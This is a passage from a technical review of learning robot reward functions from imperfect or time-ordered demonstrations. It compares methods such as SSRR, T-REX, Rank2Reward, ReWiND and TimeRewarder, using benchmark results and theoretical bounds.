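Their own method adds the constraint directly to AIRL as an extra loss term that assigns higher returns to runs with less noise. It replaces SSRR's several stages with one and achieved returns of 2,192 on HalfCheetah and 1,454 on Hopper, compared with 1,873 and 1,189 for plain AIRL.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2023) also found a smaller advantage for SSRR over D-REX in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*. They reran SSRR alongside D-REX, using PPO instead of the algorithm Chen and colleagues had used, and averaged three runs.

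| Tested by | Robot | Average demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Chen and colleagues | Hopper | 1,130 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Li and colleagues | HalfCheetah | 1,129 | 1,724 | 1,991 |
| Li and colleagues | Hopper | 1,305 | 1,316 | 1,477 |

SSRR's lead over D-REX shrank to 15 per cent on HalfCheetah and 12 per cent on Hopper, well within the spread between runs. On Atari, Li and colleagues couldn't get meaningful results from SSRR. They suspect the cause is AIRL, which has performed poorly on image inputs.

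They nonetheless agree that a ranking leaves out useful information. Their method keeps D-REX's ranking loss and also uses the size of the gap between noise levels. It assumes that the difference in return between two noisy policies is proportional to the distance between the policies, which they take to be $|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j|$ for continuous actions. The network learns similar representations for snippets from similar noise levels, and computes the reward from these representations.

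The supporting theorem only limits how far apart two returns can be, so it allows very different noise levels to have the same return. Chen and colleagues' measured curves also contradict strict proportionality. The extra term still raised the return from 1,898 to 4,956 on HalfCheetah and from 1,421 to 2,073 on Hopper. Among six Atari games, it clearly helped in four, made almost no difference in Breakout and slightly lowered the score in Pong. The size of the noise gap therefore seems worth using, even with a crude assumption, but nobody has shown that an accurate curve does better.

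### Other ways to make a policy worse

Random actions have limits as a source of bad behaviour. How much harm they do depends on when they occur, and they can't produce the worst behaviour. A HalfCheetah that acts at random stays roughly where it is, but one that runs backwards does worse. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, raised both points against their own SSRR and tried three systematic ways to degrade a policy:

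- training AIRL on ten, six, three or one of the demonstrations
- shrinking its networks from five layers to one
- increasing a penalty that forces the policy's weights towards zero

The rest of the procedure is the same, except that the degree of handicap replaces the noise level. This method needs only four or five levels, compared with SSRR's 21, but it has to train AIRL again at each one.

On HalfCheetah, the weight penalty led to a correlation of 0.996 and a return of 8,022, over six times that of the best demonstration. Smaller networks led to a return of 4,968, but fewer demonstrations led to a return of only 573, below that of the average demonstration. On Ant, all three methods had returns of about 950, below the average demonstration's 1,298, although the rewards' average correlations ranged from 0.741 to 0.941.

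A handicap doesn't reliably make a policy worse, either. Chen and colleagues report that AIRL performed well with a penalty of 1 or 100 but acted randomly with a penalty of 10. The labels would then rank a good policy below a random one. The same failure can happen with D-REX when noise does no harm. Chen and colleagues conclude that probably no single way of degrading a policy suits every task.

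### Estimating the quality of real demonstrations

A dataset from several people already contains better and worse behaviour, so a learner may not need to create that variation by adding noise. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) compares this to learning basketball from professional games, which average about 14 turnovers each. Because a spectator can often recognise good play without being able to produce it, the paper's method asks for *confidence scores*, each giving the probability that a state and action came from an optimal policy.

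If $p(x)$ is how often the state-action pair $x$ occurs in the data, $c(x)$ its confidence and $\bar{c}$ the average confidence, Bayes' rule gives its frequency under the optimal policy:

$$p_{\text{opt}}(x) = \frac{c(x)}{\bar{c}}\, p(x).$$

When half the data is optimal, a pair with confidence 0.9 has a weight of 1.8 and a pair with confidence 0.1 has a weight of 0.2. Wu and colleagues have two methods. The first trains a classifier on the small portion of the data that has confidence scores, uses it to predict confidence for the rest, and runs GAIL on the reweighted data. The second skips the classifier and trains the policy so that its behaviour, mixed with the non-optimal data, matches the whole dataset. The second method learns more slowly but performs better.

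Reweighting aims to match the best behaviour in the data rather than surpass it. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) criticises T-REX, D-REX and SSRR for the same limitation, describing them as uncovering near-optimal actions already present in the demonstrations. This criticism fits confidence weighting better than SSRR, whose HalfCheetah policy scored 2,853 after learning from a single demonstration that scored 1,085. A learner can also exceed every demonstration by combining their best parts. *LOPAL* (2026) does this by modelling how quality varies within each demonstration and generating motions that follow whichever demonstration is best at each point.

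A person still has to supply confidence scores, which *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) calls hard to obtain in the real world. *SynIL* (2026) notes that several later methods instead need someone to set aside expert data in advance. One way to avoid both is to give more weight to actions to which the learner's own policy already assigns a high probability. But if most of the data is poor, the weights shift towards the poor data. Smoothness is a simpler automatic measure. According to *SynIL*, Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026) found that training on the smooth trajectories worked better than training on all of them, though a smooth trajectory can still go to the wrong place.

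Other methods estimate each demonstrator's skill during learning. *VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) estimates it together with a reward function, treating each demonstrator's actions as a corrupted version of optimal ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) also estimates skill and reward together.

*Imitating the Imperfect* treats each demonstrator as a mixture of two unknown policies, one optimal and one suboptimal. A demonstrator's expertise is the share of state-action pairs that come from the optimal policy. The paper does not assume that noise steadily lowers performance or that bad actions are random.

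The method begins by training a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each pair. Suppose two people supply equal amounts of data, with expertise 0.9 and 0.1. If the classifier gives a probability of $q$ that a pair came from the more skilled person, the probability that the pair is optimal is $(q - 0.1)/0.8$. The pair is therefore certainly optimal when $q$ is 0.9, certainly suboptimal when $q$ is 0.1, and equally likely to be either when $q$ is 0.5.

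The real expertise levels are unknown, so the method starts from random guesses. It then alternates between scoring the pairs using the current guesses and re-estimating each person's expertise as the share of their pairs that score above one half. If the estimates collapse to nearly the same value, it starts again. The data don't show which of the two policies is the good one, so an expert checks five pairs and the method reverses all the labels if necessary. In tests on Ant, checking one pair worked about as well as checking five.

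A second stage trains a policy with the scores as its reward. Meanwhile, the scoring model keeps training on the policy's behaviour, which it treats as suboptimal, and relabels the demonstrations. These updates have to stop before the policy gets too good. Without a stopping rule, the return on Ant fell from 6,085 to 2,130 because the scoring model kept lowering the scores of behaviour that was now nearly optimal.

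The researchers simulated six demonstrators by mixing data from an early checkpoint and a fully trained agent. Expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in a harder one. The competing methods in the table had no labels showing which data was optimal.

| Robot and expertise | Average of the data | Best rival method | *Imitating the Imperfect* | Optimal policy in the data |
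|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 0.1–0.9 | 4,016 | 1,744 | 6,085 | 6,766 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.1–0.9 | 9,989 | 4,336 | 8,751 | 15,948 |
| Swimmer, 0.1–0.9 | 191 | 116 | 305 | 340 |
| Walker, 0.1–0.9 | 3,097 | 1,187 | 3,959 | 5,639 |
| Ant, 0.05–0.15 | 1,816 | 1,473 | 5,932 | 6,766 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.05–0.15 | 5,222 | 3,976 | 7,335 | 15,948 |
| Swimmer, 0.05–0.15 | 71 | 49 | 195 | 340 |
| Walker, 0.05–0.15 | 1,063 | 1,140 | 2,962 | 5,639 |

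The new method beat the other methods tested in all eight cases and the average of the data in seven. It never matched the optimal policy that supplied part of the data, so these results show that it can find good behaviour in a poor dataset, but not that it can surpass the best demonstrator. The comparison didn't include T-REX, D-REX or SSRR.

The simulated data also suits the method unusually well, because all six demonstrators share the same good and bad policies. Real people have different faults, and a fault that everyone shares equally wouldn't help the classifier tell demonstrators apart.

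The relabelling step also depends on a setting, the share of the data to count as optimal. The researchers set this to the true share, which a user wouldn't normally know. When they doubled it from 10 to 20 per cent in the harder Ant test, the return dropped from 5,932 to 1,756. Halving it to 5 per cent only reduced the return to 5,888, so it is much safer to guess too low than too high.

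## Can the order of events in time serve as a ranking?

Most recordings have timestamps, and two kinds of method use them to get a ranking without extra labelling. The first ranks somebody's successive attempts at practising a task, assuming that later attempts are better. The second ranks the moments within a single successful attempt, assuming that later moments are closer to the goal. Either assumption can hold without the other, and the resulting rewards differ in how far they let a policy surpass its demonstrations.

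### Watching a learner improve

T-REX can learn from a learner's practice attempts by ranking them by time instead of quality. Brown and colleagues tested this on their three simulated robots, reusing the same demonstrations but ranking them in the order the PPO agent had produced them. The table gives the distance travelled.

| Task and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true return | T-REX, ranked by time |
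|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

With the time-based ranking, the policies went farther than the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases, as many as with the true ranking. The highest figure, 154.7 on HalfCheetah, came with a large spread between trials, with a standard deviation of 57.4 compared with 3.8 for the true ranking. Brown and colleagues write that the time-ordered policies beat GAIL and BCO everywhere except Ant stage 2, but in their results GAIL was also ahead on Hopper stage 3, with 12.6 against 11.2.

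The test was easy in two respects. The researchers used true returns to choose the recordings for each stage, so the test still depended on the true reward. And a PPO agent trained on the true reward probably improves more steadily than most people do. A person gets tired, tries a new technique, or practises one part of a task while another gets worse, and each of these puts wrong labels into the ranking.

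Changes that have nothing to do with skill can also affect the reward. Suppose the clumsy runner practises from dawn until noon. The later runs are faster but also take place in brighter light, so training raises the weights on both speed and brightness. D-REX avoids this problem because the noise it adds doesn't change the light.

An observer who knows how the learner learns can infer more than a ranking from the recordings. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes this setting, which Jacq and colleagues had proposed a year earlier as Learning from a Learner. The observer has the learner's policy at several points in training and recordings of each one, and looks for a reward that explains every change from one policy to the next.

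A runner who chooses between long and short strides shows how this works. Let the probability of a long stride be $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and let the two strides earn rewards $r_L$ and $r_S$. A learner that follows the gradient of its expected reward, with learning rate $\alpha$, changes $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, p(1-p)\,(r_L - r_S).$$

If $p$ is one half, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\theta$ rises by 0.05, then a long stride must be worth 2 more than a short one. Even an error-free ranking can't reveal the size of this difference. But the inference depends on knowing the learning rate $\alpha$. If it were 0.2, the same change in $\theta$ would imply a difference of 1.

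*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) no longer requires the learner's policies, only its trajectories. It still assumes gradient updates with a small, known learning rate, which nobody could measure in a person. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, make weaker assumptions, for example that the learner's average shortfall against the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring the reward and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

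### Ranking the moments of one demonstration

Within a single demonstration, the training examples are pairs of video frames. If $u_\theta(s)$ is the network's score for a frame and $s_1, \dots, s_T$ are the frames in order, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i<j} \log \frac{e^{u_\theta(s_j)}}{e^{u_\theta(s_i)} + e^{u_\theta(s_j)}}.$$

This is the T-REX loss applied to single states from the same recording. (T-REX itself uses time in a small way when it chooses where snippets start.) Nobody has to rank anything, and one demonstration of 100 frames supplies 4,950 pairs, but the method assumes that the demonstrator was making progress toward the goal.

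Suppose a robot arm carries a cup to a shelf three steps away, and the demonstrator backs up once on the way. The six frames show the cup at positions 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3. Of the 15 pairs of frames, 12 have correct labels, two compare a position with itself, and one is wrong because the cup moved back from 2 to 1. Four pairs compare position 1 with position 2, and position 2 is labelled as better in three of them. If the network can give each position any score, the best fit gives position 2 a 75 per cent chance of being preferred and a score higher by $\log 3$, or about 1.1, so the backward step weakens the preference but doesn't reverse it.

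Ranking frames by time can do more damage when the demonstrator is searching. Suppose someone moving an ultrasound probe passes over a tumour for two frames without noticing it, looks at empty tissue for five frames, and then returns to the tumour. If the recording stops after one more frame, ten pairs rank the empty tissue higher and only five rank the tumour higher, so the network learns to avoid the tumour. If the person instead holds the probe there for four frames, 20 pairs rank the tumour higher and ten rank the empty tissue higher. Most of these labels are correct if the demonstrator spends longer at the good place after the detour than before it.

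### Demonstrations that include a search

*Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking* (Burke, Lu and colleagues, 2020) builds on the fact that people tend to stop searching once they have found what they are looking for. The method compares pairs of images from the same scan using the Bradley–Terry formula, which allows the later image to be worse. It also requires images that look alike to have similar rewards. A clear view of the target therefore gets a similar reward whether it comes early or late in the scan, and the reward can fall during the search.

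The main baseline was maximum entropy IRL, a standard method that assumes demonstrators are exponentially more likely to choose trajectories with higher returns. It tends to assign high rewards to whatever appears often in the demonstrations, including places where a demonstrator searched without success. A second baseline assumes that the reward increases linearly from the first frame to the last.

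The researchers first tested the three methods in 100 simulated grid worlds, each with five demonstrations and a target in an unknown place. The table gives the average true return of a policy trained on each reward.

| Demonstrations | Temporal ranking | Maximum entropy IRL | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target | 9.51 | 9.58 | 7.39 |
| Search first | 7.42 | 3.31 | 2.77 |

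Temporal ranking did about as well as maximum entropy IRL when the demonstrator knew the way, and more than twice as well when the demonstrator had to search. The results varied a lot between trials, with standard deviations between 4 and 6.

In the test on a real robot, a person guided the arm through ten scans of a soft container filled with ultrasound gel, which hid a lump of Blu Tack about 3 centimetres long. Temporal ranking used 50,000 pairs of images from these scans, whereas maximum entropy IRL treated the scans as ten examples. The robot then searched by itself for the position with the highest learned reward, 15 times with each method. It found the lump consistently with temporal ranking, but missed it more often with maximum entropy IRL. On a scale derived from human comparisons, its final images had an average rating of 0.254 with temporal ranking and 0.119 with maximum entropy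 IRL.

The approach can fail if the images are not compressed first. Burke and colleagues normally compress each image with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct images from a short code. When they trained the reward without this step, it rose almost steadily throughout each scan and agreed with human ratings about as poorly as the straight line did. They think the reward network overfitted to insignificant differences between images. Such differences can be enough to tell an early frame from a late one, even if they are unrelated to the target.

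### States that no demonstration contains

Burke and colleagues' robot only had to choose where to put a probe. A robot that learns a whole task by trial and error will visit many states that no demonstration contains, and a score trained only on successful videos can be far too high there. In *Rank2Reward*, Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024) trained a score with the frame-ranking loss on 20 demonstrations in a simulated maze, then mapped it over the whole maze. Some areas the demonstrator never visited got high scores, and always moving towards a higher score did not necessarily lead to the goal.

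Their remedy is a second network, $D$, which learns to distinguish the demonstrator's states from the policy's. If $p(s)$ is the ranking score squeezed between 0 and 1 by a sigmoid, the reward is

$$\hat{R}(s) = \log p(s) + \alpha \log \frac{D(s)}{1 - D(s)}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, an unfamiliar state with a high progress score of 0.9 has a reward of $-0.11 - 2.20 = -2.31$ if $D$ gives only a 10 per cent probability that it came from a demonstration. A familiar state halfway through the task, with a progress score of 0.6 and $D$ at one half, has a reward of $-0.51$, so training steers the policy toward the familiar state. $D$ keeps training as the policy changes, so the reward for a newly discovered loophole soon falls.

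In simulation, Yang and colleagues tested Rank2Reward on eight tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a robot arm handles objects on a table. It clearly outperformed the other methods on four of them, including hammering and assembly, but another method did noticeably better at pushing an object and opening a door. On a real arm, Rank2Reward learned all six tasks they tried, taking under two hours for each of the harder ones. GAIL, which has the classifier but no progress score, failed completely on three of the six. In a sweeping task, it left 60 per cent of the objects on the table, while Rank2Reward left none.

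### Progress models and rewound video

Since 2025, much of the work on temporal order has moved from ranking frames to predicting how much of a task is complete. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, train a network on video and a written instruction such as "close the door". For frame $t$ of a successful demonstration with $T$ frames, the target is simply $t/T$, and the main part of the loss is

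$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\hat{R}_\theta(s_{1:t}, \text{instruction}) - \frac{t}{T}\Big)^2.$$

If the video and the instruction don't match, the target is zero throughout.

A network trained only on successes might learn that progress always rises. Zhang and colleagues therefore run part of each video backwards. For example, they could cut a ten-frame video of a robot picking up a cup after frame 6, when the gripper has just closed, and append frames 5, 4 and 3. The result looks like a robot that grasps a cup and drops it. The progress targets rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

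Rewinding video made the model clearly better at putting failed, nearly successful and successful attempts in the right order. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.56 without rewound video to 0.82 with it.

They then used the reward to teach robots new tasks. On eight Meta-World tasks with no demonstrations in the model's training data, policies succeeded 79 per cent of the time after 100,000 steps of practice. That was about twice the rate of the best competing method, which trains its reward to score later frames higher. On a pair of real robot arms, an hour of practice raised the average success rate on five tasks from 12 to 68 per cent, compared with a rise from 8 to 10 per cent for the competing method.

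*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) predicts the distance in time between two frames instead of the position of a single frame. For frames $u$ and $v$ of a video, the target is $(v-u)/(T-1)$. This is positive when the second frame is later and negative when it is earlier, so each pair in reverse order serves as an example of lost progress. Training favours pairs that are close together because the reward for each step is the predicted distance between one frame and the next. Without the reversed pairs, performance dropped sharply on two tasks in which the robot often fails to grasp the object.

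TimeRewarder used 100 successful videos for each of ten Meta-World tasks, plus a signal indicating when the robot had succeeded. It reached nearly perfect success on nine of the tasks within 200,000 steps. It also beat Meta-World's own detailed, hand-written reward on nine tasks. Liu and colleagues think this is because the hand-written reward gives little guidance before the robot touches the object.

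Liang and colleagues also train Robometer on rewound video. For some comparisons, they pair a forward clip with a rewound clip of the same demonstration and label the forward one as better. *Dream2Reward* (2026) lists several models that use other kinds of negative examples, including RoboReward, which gives videos new instructions and cuts them short, and VLAC, which trains on mismatched samples.

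### Where time and progress differ

Researchers often test a progress model by checking whether its predictions rise steadily through a successful video it hasn't seen. A model that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect score, so the test can reveal little about how well a model judges the quality of an attempt. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, adding comparisons and failed attempts to Robometer's training doubled its score for ordering attempts by quality, but only raised the correlation between its predictions and time from 0.93 to 0.94.

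The risk that a network will merely track elapsed time also limits what it should receive as input. ReWiND's network needs some information about the order of frames, since a video of pushing looks like pulling when played in reverse. But when Zhang and colleagues marked every frame with its position, the output's correlation with time in new demonstrations rose from 0.79 to 0.85, while its correlation with the quality of attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.71. The final model marks only the first frame. To avoid a related shortcut, Liang and colleagues cut every video down to eight frames so that their network can't use length to judge quality.

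If a demonstrator pauses for 30 of a video's 100 frames, the targets rise by 0.3 while nothing happens. Pausing at the end is worse. If a robot finishes after 80 frames and the camera keeps running, the remaining frames all show the same finished task, but their targets run from 0.8 to 1, so the model learns to score it at about 0.9. Operators often stop recording late, and Liang and colleagues checked ten trajectories from each data source to find out when the task really ended.

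**Repeated states.** Liu and colleagues give the example of a robot that reaches towards a drawer, puts an object in, and draws its hand back. The hand passes through the same position twice, once four steps before the goal and once one step before it. A model that sees one frame at a time predicts the average, 2.5. The next step on the way in, which is three steps from the goal, then looks like a step backwards, so the robot loses reward for a correct move. Tasks such as stirring and scrubbing consist almost entirely of repeated states. The same problem arises with a running robot if the camera follows it, because one stride looks like the next.

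A longer history can distinguish the two visits, and Liu and colleagues suggest giving the model several frames at once. But a history also helps a network infer how much time has passed, so this fix for repeated states can make the model go back to simply tracking elapsed time.

A state can look like one from late in a demonstration even when the robot has made no progress. In one of Liu and colleagues' own tests, a robot went through the motions of opening a window without touching the handle. The scores from Rank2Reward and another progress model rose anyway, because the arm was in the right places. TimeRewarder's score rose only when the robot made real contact. The researchers picked this single trajectory as an illustration, so it shows that the failure occurs but not how often.

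**Mistakes that rewinding can't imitate.** A rewound video contains only frames from a success, so it can show a cup returning to the table the way it came, but never a cup lying broken on the floor. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) add in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* that reversed sequences may be physically impossible and needn't resemble the way robots actually fail and recover. Zhang and colleagues had considered impossible sequences harmless because a real robot will never produce them, but that doesn't address the lack of resemblance to real failures and recoveries.

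Wang and colleagues therefore collected real mistakes. Their dataset has 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels or scanning medicine bottles, and people marked each stage of the task and each error, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. During an error, the progress target falls as fast as it had been rising, but not below zero. If progress had reached 0.5 at a rate of 0.01 per frame, a 20-frame error would bring it down to 0.3, and the target would then rise faster to reach the end of the stage on time. The rate of the fall is a convention, so dropping a bottle lowers the target by the same amount as fumbling with it for equally long.

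Their model, REMORA, also deals with repeated states. It keeps a small memory of earlier frames and predicts a probability for each level of progress instead of a single number. In the drawer example, the prediction could peak at both four steps and one step from the goal. REMORA picks the peak closest to its previous estimate, which would be correct on both visits, while the average of 2.5 would be wrong each time. REMORA tracked progress more accurately than SARM, an earlier model that learns from reversed video. But real mistakes are scarce even in this dataset. The 1,953 parcel recordings contain only 18 marked errors, and every recording in the collection ends in success.

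### Paying for progress or for its increase

The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2026) warns that an accurate progress model may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot. One reason is that a reward can use the same progress estimate in two ways. ReWiND's reward at each step is the current progress value, while TimeRewarder's is the increase since the previous step.

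An example shows why the choice matters. A robot has at most ten steps, and its attempt ends as soon as it succeeds. The sums below include no discount or success bonus.

| Behaviour | Progress after each step | Sum of values | Sum of increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes quickly | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Finishes slowly | 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Lingers near the goal | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, then 0.9 seven times | 7.8 | 0.9 |
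| Goes back and forth | 0.25, then 0.5 and 0.75 in turn | 5.75 | 0.5 |

If the robot's reward at each step is the value itself, its best option is to stop just short of the goal and wait. Finishing quickly is the worst of the four options, because the reward stops when the robot finishes. If the reward is instead the change in value, waiting adds nothing, the gains and losses from going back and forth cancel out, and the two ways of finishing tie for the highest total reward. A discount factor below 1 then makes the quicker finish better than the slower one.

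The two rewards are more alike than the table suggests. Write $P(s)$ for the progress value. For an attempt that never ends,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)\big] = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} P(s_t) \;-\; P(s_0).$$

The discounted sum of increases equals the discounted sum of values multiplied by a positive constant, minus the starting value, so the two sums rank policies in the same order. The rankings can differ only when attempts can end. A robot rewarded by value stops receiving reward when the attempt ends, while a robot rewarded by increase keeps the reward it has accumulated, as if it had stayed at the goal forever.

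ReWiND ends the attempt on success but adds a bonus, which can remove the incentive to linger if it is large enough. In the table, the bonus would have to exceed 5.3, the gap between lingering and finishing quickly. With no time limit and a discount factor of 0.99, waiting at 0.9 forever gives a total discounted reward of 90, so the bonus would have to exceed 89. These figures are calculated, not measured on a real robot, and the success rates of ReWiND's policies suggest that lingering wasn't a major problem there. A designer could also let the attempt continue after success. The reward per step would then be 1 for finishing and 0.9 for waiting, but a small error in the progress estimate could give waiting the higher reward.

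Rewarding the increase is close to potential-based shaping, a technique that Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Liu and colleagues start from it in their theory. If $V$ is the distance still to go, the shaping reward is

$$r_t = V(s_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1}).$$

The discounted sum of the shaping reward over $T$ steps is $V(s_0) - \gamma^T V(s_T)$. If the attempt never ends, the second term vanishes and every policy receives the same total. The shaping reward can therefore guide a robot as it learns, but the success signal determines which policy is best. TimeRewarder's actual reward omits $\gamma$, so it favours early progress even without the success signal.

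The sums also cancel only if the increases are differences in a single progress value. TimeRewarder predicts each increase separately from two frames. If it scored a step forward at 0.05 and the same step back at −0.04, every round trip would earn 0.01, and a robot could repeat it until time ran out. Training on both orders of the frames pushes the two predictions towards equal and opposite values but doesn't guarantee them. *Large Reward Models* (2026) points out that predicting an increase has a practical advantage, because the model only has to detect whether the robot has improved since an earlier frame, and its scores don't need to mean the same thing in every situation. That paper uses separate rewards for improvement, the overall level of progress and completion.

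### A better result or only a faster one

A progress scale counts the last frame of a successful demonstration as complete. If the demonstrator always puts the cup down a little off-centre, an off-centre cup gets the maximum score, and a better-placed one can't score higher. A policy can still improve on the demonstrator by failing less often or by working faster. For example, it can skip a pause, or take a shortcut from a progress value of 0.3 to 0.7 and gain the whole increase at once. Rank2Reward discourages shortcuts because its second network penalises states that the demonstrator didn't visit.

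The experiments above offer little evidence that these learners surpass their demonstrators. TimeRewarder beat a hand-written reward, but its videos came from scripted policies that could already do the tasks. ReWiND's gain from 12 to 68 per cent is relative to its own starting policy rather than its demonstrators. In the ultrasound experiment, the robot's final images were still noisier than the human demonstrators'. People spread the gel evenly as they scan, which the robot couldn't do, and can adjust settings such as contrast, which the researchers kept fixed.

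Ranking successive attempts has worked better, at least in simulation. T-REX's HalfCheetah policy, trained on time-ordered attempts, covered a distance of 154.7, compared with 89.9 for the best demonstration, because the order of the attempts contained information about what made one run better than another. A progress model could get the same kind of information from comparisons between successes, such as a centred cup and an off-centre one. Robometer's comparisons don't provide it, because Robometer assigns every expert demonstration the same final progress of 1.

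## When does theory guarantee a result better than the demonstrator?

Someone training a robot for a new task usually can't score it with the true reward, and would like to know in advance whether the robot will outperform its demonstrator. Several theorems give conditions that guarantee this, but most of the conditions involve quantities that they can't measure either.

### A sufficient condition

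Brown and colleagues prove one such theorem in the D-REX paper. They assume that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, $\hat{R}(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, and that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. The features can be the outputs of a neural network's last hidden layer, so this is less restrictive than it sounds. The true reward differs from the learned one by an error $e(s)$. Write $\pi^*$ for the best policy under the true reward, $\hat{\pi}$ for the learner's policy and $J(\mathcal{D} \mid R^*)$ for the average true return of the demonstrations. The learner is certain to beat that average if

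$$J(\pi^* \mid R^*) - J(\mathcal{D} \mid R^*) \;>\; \|\mu(\pi^*) - \mu(\hat{\pi})\|_\infty + \frac{2 \max_s |e(s)|}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is how far the demonstrator falls short of the optimal policy. The first term on the right is the feature mismatch, the largest gap in any single feature between the totals that the optimal policy and the learner accumulate. The second term is the largest loss in return that errors in the learned reward can cause.

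The proof shows that the learner's shortfall can't exceed the right side. Because the true reward is the learned reward plus the error, the learner's shortfall is $w \cdot (\mu(\pi^*) - \mu(\hat{\pi}))$ plus the difference between the errors that the two policies accumulate. The first part is at most the feature mismatch, since the weights add up to at most 1. Each policy's accumulated error is at most $\max_s|e(s)|/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value, so the two differ by at most twice that amount. If the demonstrator's shortfall exceeds the right side, the learner is therefore better. The same argument works for the best demonstration, with its shortfall on the left side. The minus sign before the error term in the last line of the published proof is a misprint.

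With a discount factor of 0.99, a largest error of 0.01 per step amounts to 2 units of return, and an error of 0.05 amounts to 10. If the demonstrator falls 10 units short of optimal, the theorem guarantees an improvement at the smaller error only if the feature mismatch is below 8, and at the larger error it guarantees none, even with zero mismatch.

The theorem doesn't require the learner to have the same body or actions as the demonstrator, since it involves only features and rewards. But its condition is hard to check because the feature mismatch compares the learner with the optimal policy, which nobody has. The mismatch can also be large between policies with equal returns, such as one that passes an obstacle on the left and another that passes it on the right.

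A slightly different argument removes this term. Suppose the learner's policy comes within $\eta$ of the highest possible return under the learned reward, and write $E$ for $\max_s|e(s)|/(1-\gamma)$. Replacing one reward with the other changes any policy's return by at most $E$, so

$$J(\pi^* \mid R^*) \le J(\pi^* \mid \hat{R}) + E \le J(\hat{\pi} \mid \hat{R}) + \eta + E \le J(\hat{\pi} \mid R^*) + \eta + 2E.$$

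The learner's shortfall is now at most $\eta + 2E$, and $\eta$ depends only on how well the optimiser did its job.

The worst-case error is the bigger obstacle, because the theorem needs the largest error in any state and a test on recorded runs can only measure the error in recorded states. The condition can also fail when the learned reward is perfectly good. If the learned reward is half the true one, both have the same best policy. But with true rewards of up to 1, the error reaches 0.5 and the theorem's penalty for it is 100 units, as much as any policy can earn. This could plausibly happen, because a ranking doesn't determine the reward's scale.

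### What each comparison rules out

Comparisons can reduce the error by ruling out wrong rewards. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, let $\Phi_i$ be the features that trajectory $\tau_i$ accumulates. If $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$, the true weights satisfy

$$w \cdot (\Phi_j - \Phi_i) > 0.$$

This inequality holds only on one side of a flat surface through the origin, so a single comparison eliminates half of all possible weights. Brown and colleagues define the *ambiguity* of a reward as the volume of weights that remain.

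They give a small example in which a ranking reveals more about the reward than an expert's demonstrations do. Three actions lead from a start state to three different states, and the expert always goes to the best one. A reward of 1 for that state and 0 for the other two explains the expert's behavior perfectly, even if one of those two is far worse than the other. An agent with this reward would have no reason to avoid the worst state if the best one became unreachable. A reward that fits a ranking of all three trajectories must give each of the three states a different value.

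They also prove that a complete ranking of all policies leaves no more ambiguity than knowledge of the optimal policy. Knowing the optimal policy means knowing that it is at least as good as every other policy, and a complete ranking contains those comparisons plus the ones among the other policies. But nobody has a complete ranking, and a ranking of a dozen poor demonstrations includes no comparison with the optimal policy, so it may well leave more ambiguity than one good expert would.

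Brown and colleagues' most striking claim is that $k$ random comparisons cut the ambiguity to about $1/2^k$ of its original size, so that seven are enough to remove 99 per cent of it. Their derivation assumes that each new comparison eliminates half of the wrong weights that are still left. In fact, a comparison in a random direction separates two sets of weights with a probability proportional to the angle between them. It eliminates half of the weights at right angles to the true ones but few of those nearby. Averaging over all directions gives the share that survives seven random comparisons:

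| Number of features | Share of weights left |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% |
| Very many | 0.8% |

With two features, the share of possible weights left after $k$ comparisons is $1/(k+1)$, so reducing it to 1 per cent takes 99 comparisons. The claim is right for a large number of features, but removing most of the weights then does little to identify the true ones. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one. After seven comparisons have removed 99 per cent of the weights, a typical remaining weight vector still makes an angle of almost 90 degrees with the true one, so the two are practically unrelated.

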